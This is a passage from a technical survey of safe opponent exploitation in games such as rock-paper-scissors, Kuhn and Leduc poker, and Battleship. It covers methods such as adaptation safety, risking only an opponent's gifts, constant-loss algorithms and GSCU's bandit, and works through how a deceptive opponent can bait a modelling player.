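Ge and colleagues instead require what they call adaptation safety, meaning the new strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint. In their rock-paper-scissors example, the blueprint plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it loses 1/4 of a point a round. Changing the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 wins 1/4 instead, and both strategies have an exploitability of 1/4. The best strategy within this limit is 7/12, 1/12 and 4/12, which wins 1/2.

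Their method, Opponent-eXploitation Search, maximises the same average improvement as before but rejects any strategy that does worse than the blueprint against even one possible hand. In the example with two hands, it would reject a strategy that loses a chip against the strong hand, whatever the model predicted. The deceiver then gains nothing from the false impression, but against an honest opponent the modeller gives up an average of 2.2 chips. The method has no α to choose, and its guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy.

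In Leduc and in Flop Hold'em, a larger poker game, the resulting strategies were less exploitable than the blueprint, even when the model was badly wrong. When Ge and colleagues also gave each method a model of a flawed opponent and then had it play a near-equilibrium one, their method did best in both games. Against unchanged opponents, the search version of the restricted Nash response won more in Leduc when the model was nearly right, but its results fell sharply as the model's errors grew.

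The tests against a changed opponent used a fixed replacement, not an opponent that planned the change to exploit the modeller. Exploitability covers a planned change too, because it limits what any opponent can win on average in a single game. But two equally exploitable strategies can differ in how easily an opponent finds the weakness. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the blueprint is weak against scissors and the adapted strategy is weak against paper. An opponent might never discover the first weakness, but a deceiver who caused the adaptation knows about the second. The modeller could therefore lose more in practice than it would have with the blueprint, although the guarantee still holds.

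The guarantee also depends on the quality of the blueprint. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, the modeller can adapt only by choosing among equilibrium strategies, and rock-paper-scissors has only one.

### Exploiting mistakes that come later

To exploit more, a search has to use the model's predictions of what the opponent will do next. The method that Milec and colleagues first proposed in 2021 computes a restricted Nash response a few moves ahead and assumes perfect play after that. In some tests in Leduc, it won more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. With *p* at 0.5, its exploitability could in theory equal its gain, but rarely reached a tenth of that gain. The method is too slow for long games such as Stratego because it has to keep track of earlier parts of the game to measure its exploitability correctly.

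It also misses mistakes that lie beyond its search depth. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) shows this with a version of Battleship in which each player hides a one-square ship on a 2 × 2 grid. The opponent shoots second and always leaves the top-left corner until last, so a modeller that hides its ship there always wins. The earlier method did not find this placement when it looked only one or two opponent moves ahead. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, it averaged 0.25, which is the minimax value.

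The new method gives both players a small set of complete strategies to choose from at the depth limit. In the half of the modified game where the opponent follows the model, the model replaces the opponent's set, so the search takes later mistakes into account. The method averaged 1 at every depth. In Leduc, it earned 4.2 against one predictable opponent and 2.3 against another, while the earlier method earned 1 against each. Against 1,000 randomly generated strategies, it earned only slightly more than the earlier method, 2.54 to 2.48. These Leduc comparisons used *p* = 1, which means no hedging.

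The method also found the safe corner in a 5 × 5 version of Battleship with more than 10⁵⁰ possible histories. When the opponent occasionally shot at that corner early, the search still chose the right placement in 83% to 100% of trials, depending on how many simulated games it used.

A deceiver has more to manipulate when the modeller predicts later moves. Suppose an opponent in the 2 × 2 game avoids the corner for several games and then shoots there first. A modeller that always hides its ship in the corner now wins only if its own first shot hits, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average falls from 0.75 above the minimax value to 0.75 below it, which is −0.5. Hiding the ship in the corner only some of the time reduces the gain and the risk in the same proportion, so in this game a restricted Nash response is no better than a coin toss. It mixes evenly when *p* is below one half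 and always uses the corner when *p* is above it.

If the sets contain every strategy that could matter, the new method produces an exact restricted Nash response. Even for a medium-sized Battleship game, that would take about 10²⁵ strategies. In Leduc, Milec and colleagues gave the modeller only two strategies, one very passive and one very aggressive, and the method could not find an unexploitable strategy at any value of *p*. With such small sets, a low *p* does not guarantee low exploitability, and the modeller would need to check its worst case separately to know how much a deceiver could win.

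## Risking only what the opponent has already given away

A modeller that accepts a small possible loss in every game can lose a lot over a long match. To be safe, it has to average at least the minimax value over a match of any length. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015; conference version 2012) showed that a modeller can do this and still exploit its opponent, provided it risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it.

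### Gifts

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that an opponent's mistake is a gift if the modeller has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the modeller earns more than the minimax value without risk.

Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. The even mix is the only equilibrium strategy, and every move averages zero against it, so even an opponent who always throws rock is playing a best response to it. A safe player can therefore never leave the even mix. If it did so after some run of moves, an opponent who knew this could mix evenly until that run came up by chance, throw the best reply in the next round, and then go back to mixing evenly. The player would average less than zero in that round and zero in all the others.

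In a variant of the game, the opponent has a fourth move, the pebble, which works like rock except that it only ties with scissors. Rock does at least as well as the pebble against every move, so the opponent never has a good reason to throw the pebble. The minimax value is still zero, and the even mix is still the modeller's only equilibrium strategy. But the pebble loses to paper and beats nothing, so each time the opponent throws it against the even mix, the modeller receives a gift of a third of a point on average.

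### Keeping count of the gifts

One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, keeps a fund, *k*, that limits how much the modeller can risk.

1. The fund starts at zero.
2. In each round, the modeller considers only strategies with an exploitability of at most *k*. It plays the one that earns the most against its opponent model.
3. After the round, the modeller works out what its mixed strategy earns on average against the move the opponent made. It adds this amount to *k* and subtracts the minimax value.

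In the example below, a deceiver throws two pebbles, and the modeller expects more of them.

| Round | Fund before | Modeller's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Deceiver's move | Modeller's expected points | Fund after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Pebble | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | Pebble | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0 |

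By the third round, the deceiver's pebbles have built up a fund that covers the full risk of always throwing paper, so the modeller throws paper. The deceiver has been waiting for this and wins a point, but the point only recovers what it lost by throwing pebbles. The modeller then returns to the even mix, leaving the deceiver with no net gain.

The algorithm is safe because the fund can never fall below zero: the modeller never risks more than the fund contains, even against the worst possible move. The fund is a running total of the modeller's expected payoffs above the minimax value, so as long as it never goes negative, the modeller averages at least the minimax value over the match.

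This argument does not rely on the opponent model, so a false model can reduce what the modeller wins but cannot make the modeller unsafe, even if the deceiver knows the algorithm and planned the whole match around it. Li and Huang list this method among those whose guarantees weaken when the model is wrong, but the proof does not support that.

One gift can be enough for the modeller to start exploiting a habit that is not itself a gift. If the opponent in the table had thrown one pebble and then rock every time, the fund would still have reached 1 after the second round, and the modeller would then have thrown paper and won a point in every later round.

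### Why lucky wins do not count

Staking the points the modeller has actually won would not be safe. Suppose both players mix evenly in the first round of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The modeller wins one time in three. If it then stakes that point by throwing paper, an opponent who knows its rule throws scissors and wins the point back. If the modeller ties or loses the first round, it has nothing to stake and mixes evenly again. The opponent recovers the modeller's lucky wins and keeps its own, so the modeller's expected total over the two rounds is −1/3.

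In poker, the deal is another source of luck, and a single hand reveals only a few of the opponent's decisions. The poker version of the algorithm therefore assumes that the opponent would make the observed moves with the observed card and play perfectly in every other situation. It credits the modeller with the average amount the modeller would win against such an opponent.

Suppose the modeller plays first in three-card Kuhn poker and uses the equilibrium strategy that bets every king. It bets a king, and the opponent calls with the jack. The modeller wins two chips, one more than if the opponent had folded. But the opponent holds the jack against a king in only one deal in six, so the fund grows by 1/6 of a chip. This method never overstates the gifts on average, and it often understates them considerably.

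### When the opponent's cards stay hidden

The calculation above requires the modeller to see the opponent's card after every hand. If it doesn't, it can stay safe by assuming the opponent held whichever card makes their play lose the least. For example, suppose the modeller bets with a jack and the opponent folds. Folding a queen is normal, but folding a king loses one chip when calling would have won two. The modeller has to assume that the card was a queen and add nothing to the fund. It may therefore never exploit an opponent whose main mistake is folding good hands.

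Hidden cards also distort the opponent model. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that a modeller that counts only the hands that reach a showdown can settle on the wrong frequencies, however many hands it sees. For example, if the opponent calls some bets with a king and folds to others, the showdowns contain only the calls, so the opponent seems never to fold a king.

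The modeller can correct this because it knows how often the opponent is dealt each card. When the modeller holds the jack, the opponent has the king half the time. If the modeller bets all its jacks and sees a king call in 40% of those hands, the opponent must have folded a king in another 10%.

In games with more betting rounds, a later fold can still hide the card. Guo's method therefore chooses strategies that carry the hand to a showdown unless the opponent folds at the decision being studied. It uses only strategies whose worst-case loss is within a set limit. Some decisions never come up under any risk-free strategy, so the modeller has to accept a possible loss to learn about them. In one test with a million hands against a player who folded too often in the last betting round, the method raised the guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692. The correction still relies on the opponent's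 strategy being fixed, so a deceiver can falsify the corrected frequencies, but the limit on losses holds even then.

### What a deceiver can still achieve

A deceiver facing a safe modeller can expect to win back at most what it lost while baiting the modeller. It can finish a particular match ahead through luck, but it cannot expect to beat the minimax value, so on average it would do at least as well by playing an equilibrium strategy from the start.

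Feigned timidity in Kuhn poker no longer works as bait, because the second player loses nothing by it against any of the first player's equilibrium strategies. It therefore adds nothing to the fund of given-away winnings that the modeller can risk, and a modeller with an empty fund does not respond to it.

When the opponent really is timid, the safe modeller gives up the whole 2/9 of a chip per hand that a best response would add, unless the opponent also makes a clear mistake, such as calling with the jack. A hedged response could start exploiting the timid player without waiting for such a mistake.

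### Results in Kuhn poker

Jeary and Turrini tested three ways of using the fund, all adapted from Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms. The first risks up to the whole fund in every hand. The second waits until the fund covers the full risk of a best response. The third saves the fund for the end of the match.

The modeller played first in a six-card version of Kuhn poker, where the minimax value for the first player is about −0.061 chips per hand. It played 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands against each of four opponents based on those in Ganzfried and Sandholm's experiments. The first played at random, and the second stayed close to equilibrium but made small errors. The third played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response. The fourth played a near-equilibrium strategy. The table shows the modeller's average winnings in chips per hand.

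| How the modeller uses the fund | Random opponent | Small errors | Switches after 100 hands | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never exploits | 0.141 | −0.038 | −0.041 | −0.061 |
| Risks up to the whole fund every hand | 0.270 | −0.036 | −0.035 | −0.061 |
| Waits to afford a best response | 0.202 | −0.037 | −0.040 | −0.061 |
| Saves the fund for the end | 0.172 | −0.037 | −0.042 | −0.061 |

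Risking the fund (what the opponent has already given away) on every hand nearly doubled the modeller's winnings against the random opponent. The modeller gained little from small errors, because they add to the fund slowly.

The opponent that switched gave away about 20 chips per match to a modeller that never exploited it. Against a modeller that risked its fund every hand, the opponent finished about 26 chips below its minimax total, so it did not win back its bait. Crediting gifts cautiously probably helped, since the opponent could win back only what the modeller had counted.

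Saving the fund for the end did slightly worse than never exploiting this opponent, because by then the opponent had stopped making mistakes. Jeary and Turrini note that the original version of this algorithm had the same problem. Their switching opponent is a crude deceiver, since it loses a lot by playing randomly as bait and always switches at the same hand. The proof also covers deceivers that plan more carefully.

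### When the equilibrium is only approximate

The algorithm requires the minimax value and an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on, but in large games such as full-scale poker, players have only approximations. Jeary and Turrini adapt the method by replacing the minimax value with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the modeller would otherwise have played. The same proof shows that adapting to the opponent cannot push the modeller's average payoff below that worst case. They call this weaker guarantee prime-safety.

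Lowering the standard also changes what counts as a gift. An opponent that fails to exploit the modeller's approximate strategy increases the amount the modeller can risk, even if the opponent makes no mistakes. In the experiments, one approximate strategy, adapted from the three-card game, guaranteed only −0.098 chips per hand in the six-card game but averaged −0.071 against the near-equilibrium opponent. The modeller could use that difference to attempt some exploitation even against an opponent that played well.

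With this larger fund, the modeller that risked its fund every hand won 0.481 chips per hand from the random opponent, compared with 0.270 when it started from a near-equilibrium strategy. But against the opponent that switched, its loss grew from 0.035 to 0.047 chips per hand. A deceiver that found the weakness in the approximate strategy could in principle take an extra 0.037 chips per hand throughout the match.

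### Other kinds of games

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its payoff. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) points out that a player following one may earn very little if the others are irrational or follow a different equilibrium. The player could instead measure gifts relative to the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do, but this assumes that all the others are trying to hurt it, even at their own expense, so the resulting strategy is very conservative.

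In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, guaranteeing a minimum payoff does not prevent deception. The receiver in the ultimatum game can guarantee itself only zero, so accepting tiny offers from a deceptive sender counts as safe. An opponent's mistake may also hurt both players, leaving the modeller with no winnings to risk.

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore treat safety as one of several requirements. They restate these in a later paper, *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*:

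- **Targeted optimality:** against opponents from a chosen class, the learner earns within ε of what a best response would earn.
- **Compatibility:** when it plays against a copy of itself, the learner earns within ε of its payoff in some Nash equilibrium, chosen so that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other.
- **Safety:** against any opponent, the learner earns within ε of the highest payoff it can guarantee.

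These targets apply to average payoffs, and the learner must meet them with high probability after an initial learning period. Safety alone would allow endless defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner that copies the learner's last move, endless defection earns 1 point a round in Powers and Shoham's version, while always cooperating earns 3. The first requirement rules out endless defection against that partner if the chosen class includes the partner.

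The Manipulator algorithm targets opponents whose moves depend only on the last few rounds. It explores first, then chooses a strategy. If its average payoff later falls more than a set margin below the guaranteed level, it switches to a conservative policy. A deceiver with a longer memory is outside the target class, so only the safety requirement applies to it.

This is weaker protection than risking only gifts, because Manipulator's average includes lucky wins and the margin allows a loss that grows with the length of the match. In rock-paper-scissors, a margin of 0.01 points per round would allow a loss of about 10 points over 1,000 rounds. In tests of 200,000 rounds against various learners, Manipulator had the best average result in nearly every type of game, but did less well in the most adversarial ones, including rock-paper-scissors.

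### Accepting a small fixed loss

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a modeller that risks only gifts can never exploit an opponent who always throws rock, though it could if it accepted a small possible loss. In 2004 McCracken and Bowling proposed a fund that receives an extra allowance each round, such as β/*t* in round *t*. The average allowance per round shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer, but the total keeps growing. With β = 1, a deceiver could take about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds.

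The modeller could also start Ganzfried and Sandholm's fund at one point instead of zero. The same proof would then show that the modeller's expected loss over the whole match is at most one point, and the modeller could throw paper from the first round if it expected rock. However, neither version guarantees that the modeller will win any particular amount from a weak opponent.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that, on average, falls at most 1 point behind an equilibrium strategy over the whole match if payoffs in each round span a range of 1. In rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs range from −1 to 1, this limit is 2 points. The algorithm's regret against the best fixed strategy over *T* rounds also grows only in proportion to √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors.

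Like the gift method, the algorithm risks more only after it has won more. It plays a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and a no-regret learner. At first the learner has very little weight, so it can lose at most about 1 point relative to equilibrium. If the equilibrium strategy falls far enough behind the best fixed strategy, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and restarts it. By then the learner has gained at least 1 point, and it can lose at most 2 in the next phase. Before it risks 4 points it will have gained at least 3, and so on. The total expected loss therefore never exceeds 1 point.

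The guarantee has several conditions:

- The player must know an equilibrium strategy and the number of rounds in advance.
- The equilibrium strategy must give every action at least some probability δ. Otherwise the algorithm can use only the actions that appear in the equilibrium, and may miss a better reply.
- The promise of large winnings covers opponents whose strategies do not depend on what the player does. The limit on losses covers all opponents, including deceivers.

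The second condition matters because the algorithm receives only the payoff of the action it chose. Earlier work had achieved similar guarantees without this condition for players who can see what every action would have earned, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a card game, a player sees only what happened in the hand it played. Müller and colleagues prove that with such limited feedback, any algorithm with a constant loss must in some cases have regret of at least order √(*T*/δ), so rarely used actions slow exploitation.

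The settings used in the proof are very cautious. In a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors, the learner would start with a weight of 1/141. Against an opponent who always threw rock, the algorithm would take about 560 rounds to double this weight for the first time, and would win only about 5 of the 1,000 available points. In a match of a million rounds, the learner would have full control after about 230,000.

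The algorithm was much quicker in Müller and colleagues' experiments, which presumably used less cautious settings. They ran five matches of 1,000 hands of Kuhn poker against each opponent. One opponent always bluffed with the jack but otherwise played an equilibrium strategy. Equilibrium play won nothing extra from this opponent, so a modeller that relied on gifts would have had nothing to risk. The constant-loss algorithm began cautiously and then exploited the bluffs almost as well as possible. An ordinary no-regret learner lost chips while it explored but eventually won at the same rate. The constant-loss algorithm did only slightly better than equilibrium play against an opponent who played at random in a fifth of the hands and followed equilibrium in the rest.

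## Greedy when confident, conservative when in doubt

A modeller can also keep both a greedy and a conservative policy, and choose between them for each game based on how well each has done so far. Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) built a method called GSCU on this idea in *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents*.

### How GSCU works

GSCU does most of its learning before the match. Fu and colleagues record the play of many different opponents and train a variational autoencoder on the records. The encoder turns a record into a mean and a spread, which describe a range of plausible vectors for that opponent. The decoder takes a vector and a situation in the game, and returns the probability that the opponent will take each action.

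They then use reinforcement learning to train one response network, which takes the opponent's vector as an extra input. Earlier methods stored a separate best response for each known opponent, but a single network can also respond to a vector between two familiar ones.

During the match, the modeller uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the opponent's vector, *z*, based on the decoder's probabilities for the actions the opponent took. The updated beliefs are called the posterior.

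In a simple example, a vector with just one number, *z*, describes the second player in Kuhn poker. The decoder gives a probability of bluffing with the jack of 0.1 at *z* = −1, 1/3 at *z* = 0 and 0.7 at *z* = 1. The prior is a bell curve, so these three values of *z* start with relative weights of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.24. If the opponent passes with a jack three times in a row, the weights become 0.18, 0.12 and 0.007, and *z* = −1, which represents the most timid player, becomes the most likely of the three. With longer vectors the exact calculation is too slow, so GSCU fits a simpler distribution to the posterior after each episode (one complete play of the game).

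GSCU doesn't have to choose one entry from a finite list, the step that causes the failure Ganzfried proved for sampled strategies. It is still limited to opponents that the decoder can reproduce with some vector. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* that it also needs the opponent's observations and actions at the end of every episode. In poker, these include the cards in folded hands, which a real opponent would keep hidden.

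The greedy policy is the response network with the current estimate of the vector as input. The conservative policy is fixed, and in Kuhn poker it is an equilibrium strategy. Before each episode, an adversarial bandit algorithm chooses between the two. The algorithm is called adversarial because its guarantee does not assume that each policy's average reward stays the same over time.

### Choosing by results

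The standard algorithm of this kind is Exp3, which lecture notes from the University of Washington describe step by step. Each policy has a weight that starts at 1, and the modeller draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight. After the episode, the modeller converts the payoff to a loss between 0 and 1, then divides it by the probability of the policy it drew to get the estimated loss. It multiplies that policy's weight by exp(−η × the estimated loss), where η is the learning rate, and leaves the other policy's weight unchanged.

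In Kuhn poker, the loss is (2 − chips won)/4. The table shows four hands with η = 0.1, a value that suits a match of about 70 hands.

| Hand | Chance of greedy before | Policy drawn | Chips won | Loss | Estimated loss | Chance of greedy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Greedy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.488 | Conservative | −1 | 0.75 | 1.46 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.524 | Greedy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.524 |
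| 4 | 0.524 | Greedy | −2 | 1 | 1.91 | 0.476 |

The greedy policy wins a chip on the first hand, but the modeller becomes slightly less likely to use it again, because anything short of the maximum counts as a loss and the modeller has not yet tried the alternative. This evens out over many hands, because dividing each loss by the probability of using the policy makes up for the hands in which the modeller did not use it. The estimated total losses are therefore right on average.

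Despite the method's name, this procedure doesn't measure how sure the modeller is. The posterior's spread would be a natural measure of doubt, but the bandit algorithm uses only payoffs. Luck in the cards can therefore increase the weight of a greedy policy based on a vague guess, or reduce the weight of one based on an accurate model.

The bandit's regret is its expected total loss minus what it would have lost by using the better of the two policies in every episode against the same opponent behaviour. With *n* policies and *T* episodes, Exp3 keeps regret below √(2*nT* ln *n*). For two policies this bound is about 1.67√*T*, or 6.7√*T* chips in Kuhn poker, because results there span four chips.

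Fu and colleagues say that their method has lower regret than using either policy throughout. The bound shows why this can be true in a long match. A modeller that always plays greedily can fall behind equilibrium play by an amount proportional to *T* if its model is wrong, while one that always plays conservatively misses winnings proportional to *T* if the model is right. The bandit stays within an amount proportional to √*T* of whichever policy is better.

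The bound guarantees very little in a short match. Over 1,000 hands of Kuhn poker, it allows a regret of 211 chips, while a perfect response to a timid second player would win only 222 chips more than equilibrium play.

### Results against ordinary opponents

Fu and colleagues tested GSCU in Kuhn poker and in predator-prey, a two-dimensional pursuit game. It faced opponents seen in training, unseen opponents, a mixture of the two, and adaptive opponents that change their play during the test. The researchers report that GSCU did better than the leading methods of the time. In their published Kuhn poker code, the adaptive opponent begins from one of five starting points.

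Ma and colleagues later ran GSCU against their own method, PACE, and four other programs. PACE also condenses the history of play into a vector, but during training it receives an extra reward when that history reveals which opponent it faces. It therefore learns to create situations that tell it more about its opponent. In Kuhn poker, it reached a showdown in about 64% of its first ten hands, so it saw more of the opponent's cards but did somewhat worse at first.

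The Kuhn poker test consisted of 100 hands against each of ten new opponents. PACE averaged 0.047 a hand, and the next best program averaged 0.027. GSCU improved as it played, but it started too low to reach a good average within 100 hands. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its use of the equilibrium strategy.

The structure of the game supports this explanation. The modeller played first against opponents that avoided the clearly bad choices, so equilibrium play always lost 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the opponents' bluffing and calling rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect responses would win an average of 1/12 of a chip per hand. A modeller that chose randomly between equilibrium play and perfect responses, with equal probability, would average only 0.014.

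Like that coin, the bandit starts by choosing each policy with 50% probability, and these odds change slowly. Even if the greedy policy were perfect from the first hand, it would lead the conservative policy by only about 14 chips after 100 hands. At the learning rate the bound recommends, the bandit would then choose the greedy policy with about 57% probability. A player wins or loses at least one chip on every hand, so luck alone typically moves a 100-hand total by ten chips or more.

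The other two tests lasted only five episodes against each set of players. In a cooking game, where the modeller had to find out which dishes its partner would serve, PACE succeeded 55% of the time and all the other programs about 10%. GSCU's conservative policy was general-purpose and rarely made the right dish, so the partner mostly stood still and GSCU had almost nothing to learn from. In a version of predator-prey with limited vision, GSCU also failed to adapt.

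### Baiting the bandit

A deceiver can try to mislead both the posterior and the bandit by feigning a weakness and later changing its play. While it feigns the weakness, the posterior moves towards the false type and the greedy policy wins, so the bandit chooses that policy more often.

The earlier figures for feigned timidity in Kuhn poker, a gain of 2/9 of a chip per hand over equilibrium play during the bait and a loss of 4/9 after the switch, show how much this could cost. To make things hard for the modeller, assume that the greedy policy fits the timid player from the start and never corrects itself. Let *G* be the greedy policy's total lead over the conservative policy, in chips. In a match of 1,000 hands, ignoring luck, the chance of choosing the greedy policy is

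1 / (1 + exp(−*G*/152)).

Each time *G* rises or falls by a chip, the modeller gains or loses that fraction of a chip. Adding up these changes gives its result compared with equilibrium play:

152 × ln[(1 + exp(*G*/152)) / 2].

| Opponent's plan | Always greedy | With the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Timid for all 1,000 hands | +222 | +149 |
| Timid for 600 hands, then 400 after the switch | −44 | −21 |
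| Timid for 50 hands, then 950 after the switch | −411 | −95 |

The formula depends only on the final value of *G*. Long bait makes the greedy policy look good, so the bandit takes a long time to abandon it, but in a zero-sum game the deceiver loses every chip the modeller wins during the bait. After 600 hands of bait, the bandit needs 300 hands to return to even odds, and the modeller's losses in those hands exactly cancel its earlier gains. The deceiver makes a net profit only in the last 100 hands.

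A deceiver therefore does best with the shortest bait that will mislead the posterior. The formula gives a loss of at most 105 chips, however the deceiver times its switches. The formal bound of 211 is twice as large because it also allows for noise in the bandit's estimates. In practice, the posterior would start to correct itself after the switch, which would reduce the loss further.

A possible loss of 105 chips is still large compared with what the other defences could lose. A modeller that risks only gifts has an expected loss of zero, and the constant-loss algorithm described by Müller and colleagues would lose at most about 4 chips. GSCU's bandit cannot match that through better tuning. Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Lattimore that a learner that sees only the payoff of the option it chose cannot keep its loss against one option constant while also keeping its regret against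 all the others growing more slowly than *T*. The proof applies to GSCU because it treats its conservative policy as a single option. Müller and colleagues' algorithm avoids this limit by looking at the individual moves that the conservative strategy mixes.

### Forgetting the bait

If the deceiver's profit depends on an old record, the modeller could discard that record from time to time. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) analyses two ways to do this. One is Exp3S, a variant of Exp3 that redistributes a small share of the weight among all the options in every round, so that no option's weight falls too far below the others. For a match of *T* hands with *C* expected changes, the share is (*C* + 1)/*T*, which is 0.2% per hand for one change in 1,000 hands. The other is to restart the algorithm at regular intervals.

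In the Kuhn poker example, restarting every 100 hands, with the learning rate adjusted to match, turns the loss of 21 chips against the 600-hand bait into a gain of about 5. But against the 50-hand bait, the loss grows from 95 chips to about 160, because after each restart the modeller returns to the greedy policy half the time, and the deceiver is ready to exploit it. The formal limit on the loss also rises from 211 chips to 666, because the deceiver can now take up to 67 in each of ten short matches.

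Restarts therefore help against a late switch but hurt against an early one. If they follow a fixed schedule, the deceiver can also plan around them.

### What the bound means when the opponent reacts

Ordinary regret compares policies against the same opponent behaviour. If the opponent reacts to the modeller, a different policy would have produced different behaviour, so the comparison may involve a match that could never have happened. Nguyen-Tang and Arora, in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider ordinary regret inadequate for this reason and instead use policy regret, which is based on what the modeller would have earned if it had followed another policy and the opponent had reacted to that policy.

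The two can disagree completely. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the greedy policy always throws paper and the opponent knows which policy the modeller used in the previous round. The opponent throws rock after a conservative round and scissors after a greedy one. A modeller that always plays conservatively faces rock every round, so it appears to miss a point each time by not throwing paper. But if it switched to the greedy policy for good, it would win once and then lose every round.

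If a modeller using Exp3 against this opponent is greedy with probability *p*, its greedy rounds earn 1 − 2*p* on average. Exp3 raises *p* while this average is positive and lowers it when it is negative, so *p* settles around one half and the modeller averages zero. The modeller has almost no regret, yet it could have earned half a point a round by alternating between the two policies.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Online learning*, a set of lecture notes, adds that ordinary regret remains meaningful against reactive opponents in a few cases. GSCU's conservative policy in Kuhn poker is one, because an equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds however the opponent reacts. The bound therefore guarantees the modeller an expected total of at least *T* times the minimax value, minus 6.7√*T* chips, even if the deceiver knows the algorithm. GSCU is not fully safe, but any average shortfall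 below that value per hand shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer.

The half of the guarantee about the greedy policy is much weaker against a deceiver, because it ensures only that the modeller will do nearly as well as the greedy policy would have done against the moves the deceiver actually made. When the conservative policy is only a general-purpose one, as in the cooking game, the half about the conservative policy doesn't guarantee the minimax value either.

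Both halves concern averages over the bandit's random draws. *Bias no more* (2020) notes that Exp3 has a constant probability of regret proportional to *T*, although its expected regret is close to the best possible. Much of the instability comes from dividing observed losses by small probabilities. If a long run of bait has reduced the chance of choosing the conservative policy to 1%, a single conservative hand with a loss of 0.5 gives an estimated loss of 50. In a 1,000-hand match, that cuts the policy's weight by nearly three quarters, just when the modeller may need it. In *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies*, Zhu, Du and colleagues combine learned opponent vectors with Exp3.P, a variant designed to keep regret low with high probability as well as on average.

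### Adaptive opponents and deceptive ones

GSCU's tests against adaptive opponents are the closest it comes to facing a deceiver. But an adaptive opponent changes its play because it is doing badly, rather than waiting for the moment when the change would hurt the modeller most. A timid player who adapts this way loses 2/9 of a chip on every hand that the modeller plays greedily until it learns to play better, and even then it may improve only gradually.

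A deceiver also doesn't have to be adaptive. It could decide before the match to play timidly for 50 hands and then bluff every jack, whatever the modeller does. Both definitions of deception discussed earlier can cover such a plan.

Adaptive opponents do test how quickly the modeller corrects itself. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) points out that a model fitted to past play always lags behind an opponent that is still learning, so the opponent can profit from the delay without planning to. Its method tries to anticipate this learning by simulating it. It computes the opponent's best response to the modeller, then simulates further rounds of reasoning, and mixes the resulting predictions, weighting each by how well it matches the opponent's actual moves. A deceiver could influence this mixture by imitating one of the simulated opponents for a while.

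A direct test would freeze GSCU and train an opponent against it by reinforcement learning, with the total over the whole match as the reward. The opponent would then learn to set bait whenever doing so raised its total, whereas a separate reward for each hand would give it no reason to. M-FOS is one existing method for this kind of training, and *SOM* (2026) describes it as shaping other agents over long horizons without a model of how they learn. Some of the trained opponent's winnings would come from weaknesses in GSCU that have nothing to do with deception. Training a second opponent against the greedy policy with its vector held fixed would help to separate those winnings from the ones due to deception.

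### Before and after GSCU

Choosing among prepared responses is older than GSCU. Johanson and colleagues' 2007 program learned during a match which of four hedged responses to use. Bard, Johanson, Burch and Bowling developed this into what they called implicit modelling in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (2013). Before play, they computed robust responses to a range of past opponents and kept a small portfolio that covered those opponents well. During play, a bandit-style algorithm chose among the responses in limit Texas hold'em. The program's only model of its opponent was a running estimate of how much each response would earn.

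Bard and colleagues' approach has two advantages against a deceiver. Each response in the portfolio was already hedged, so choosing the wrong one could lose only a limited amount. The program also used each hand to estimate what the other responses would have earned, from how likely each was to make the same moves. This reduces the noise that slows GSCU's bandit. But the portfolio can exploit an opponent only as well as its nearest prepared response can, whereas GSCU's network can respond to opponents that fall between those the portfolio was prepared for.

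Later work has mostly moved the choice between greed and caution inside a single system. In the search method by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, one parameter sets a strategy anywhere between the two extremes, so the modeller need not commit to either for a whole hand. Another method, UAOM, adds the measure of doubt that GSCU lacks. According to *SOM*, it separately estimates how random the opponent's play is and how much the modeller does not know about it. Consistent bait would lower both estimates, so a direct measure of doubt could make a modeller more confident while it is being deceived.

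*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) drops the explicit opponent model. One network takes the record of recent games as input and outputs the next action, and its parameters stay fixed during the match. How well it can distinguish opponents depends largely on how long a record it can take in, but a longer record requires a larger network and more training. The record's length also limits bait, because an opponent's false reputation disappears once the games that built it drop out of the record.

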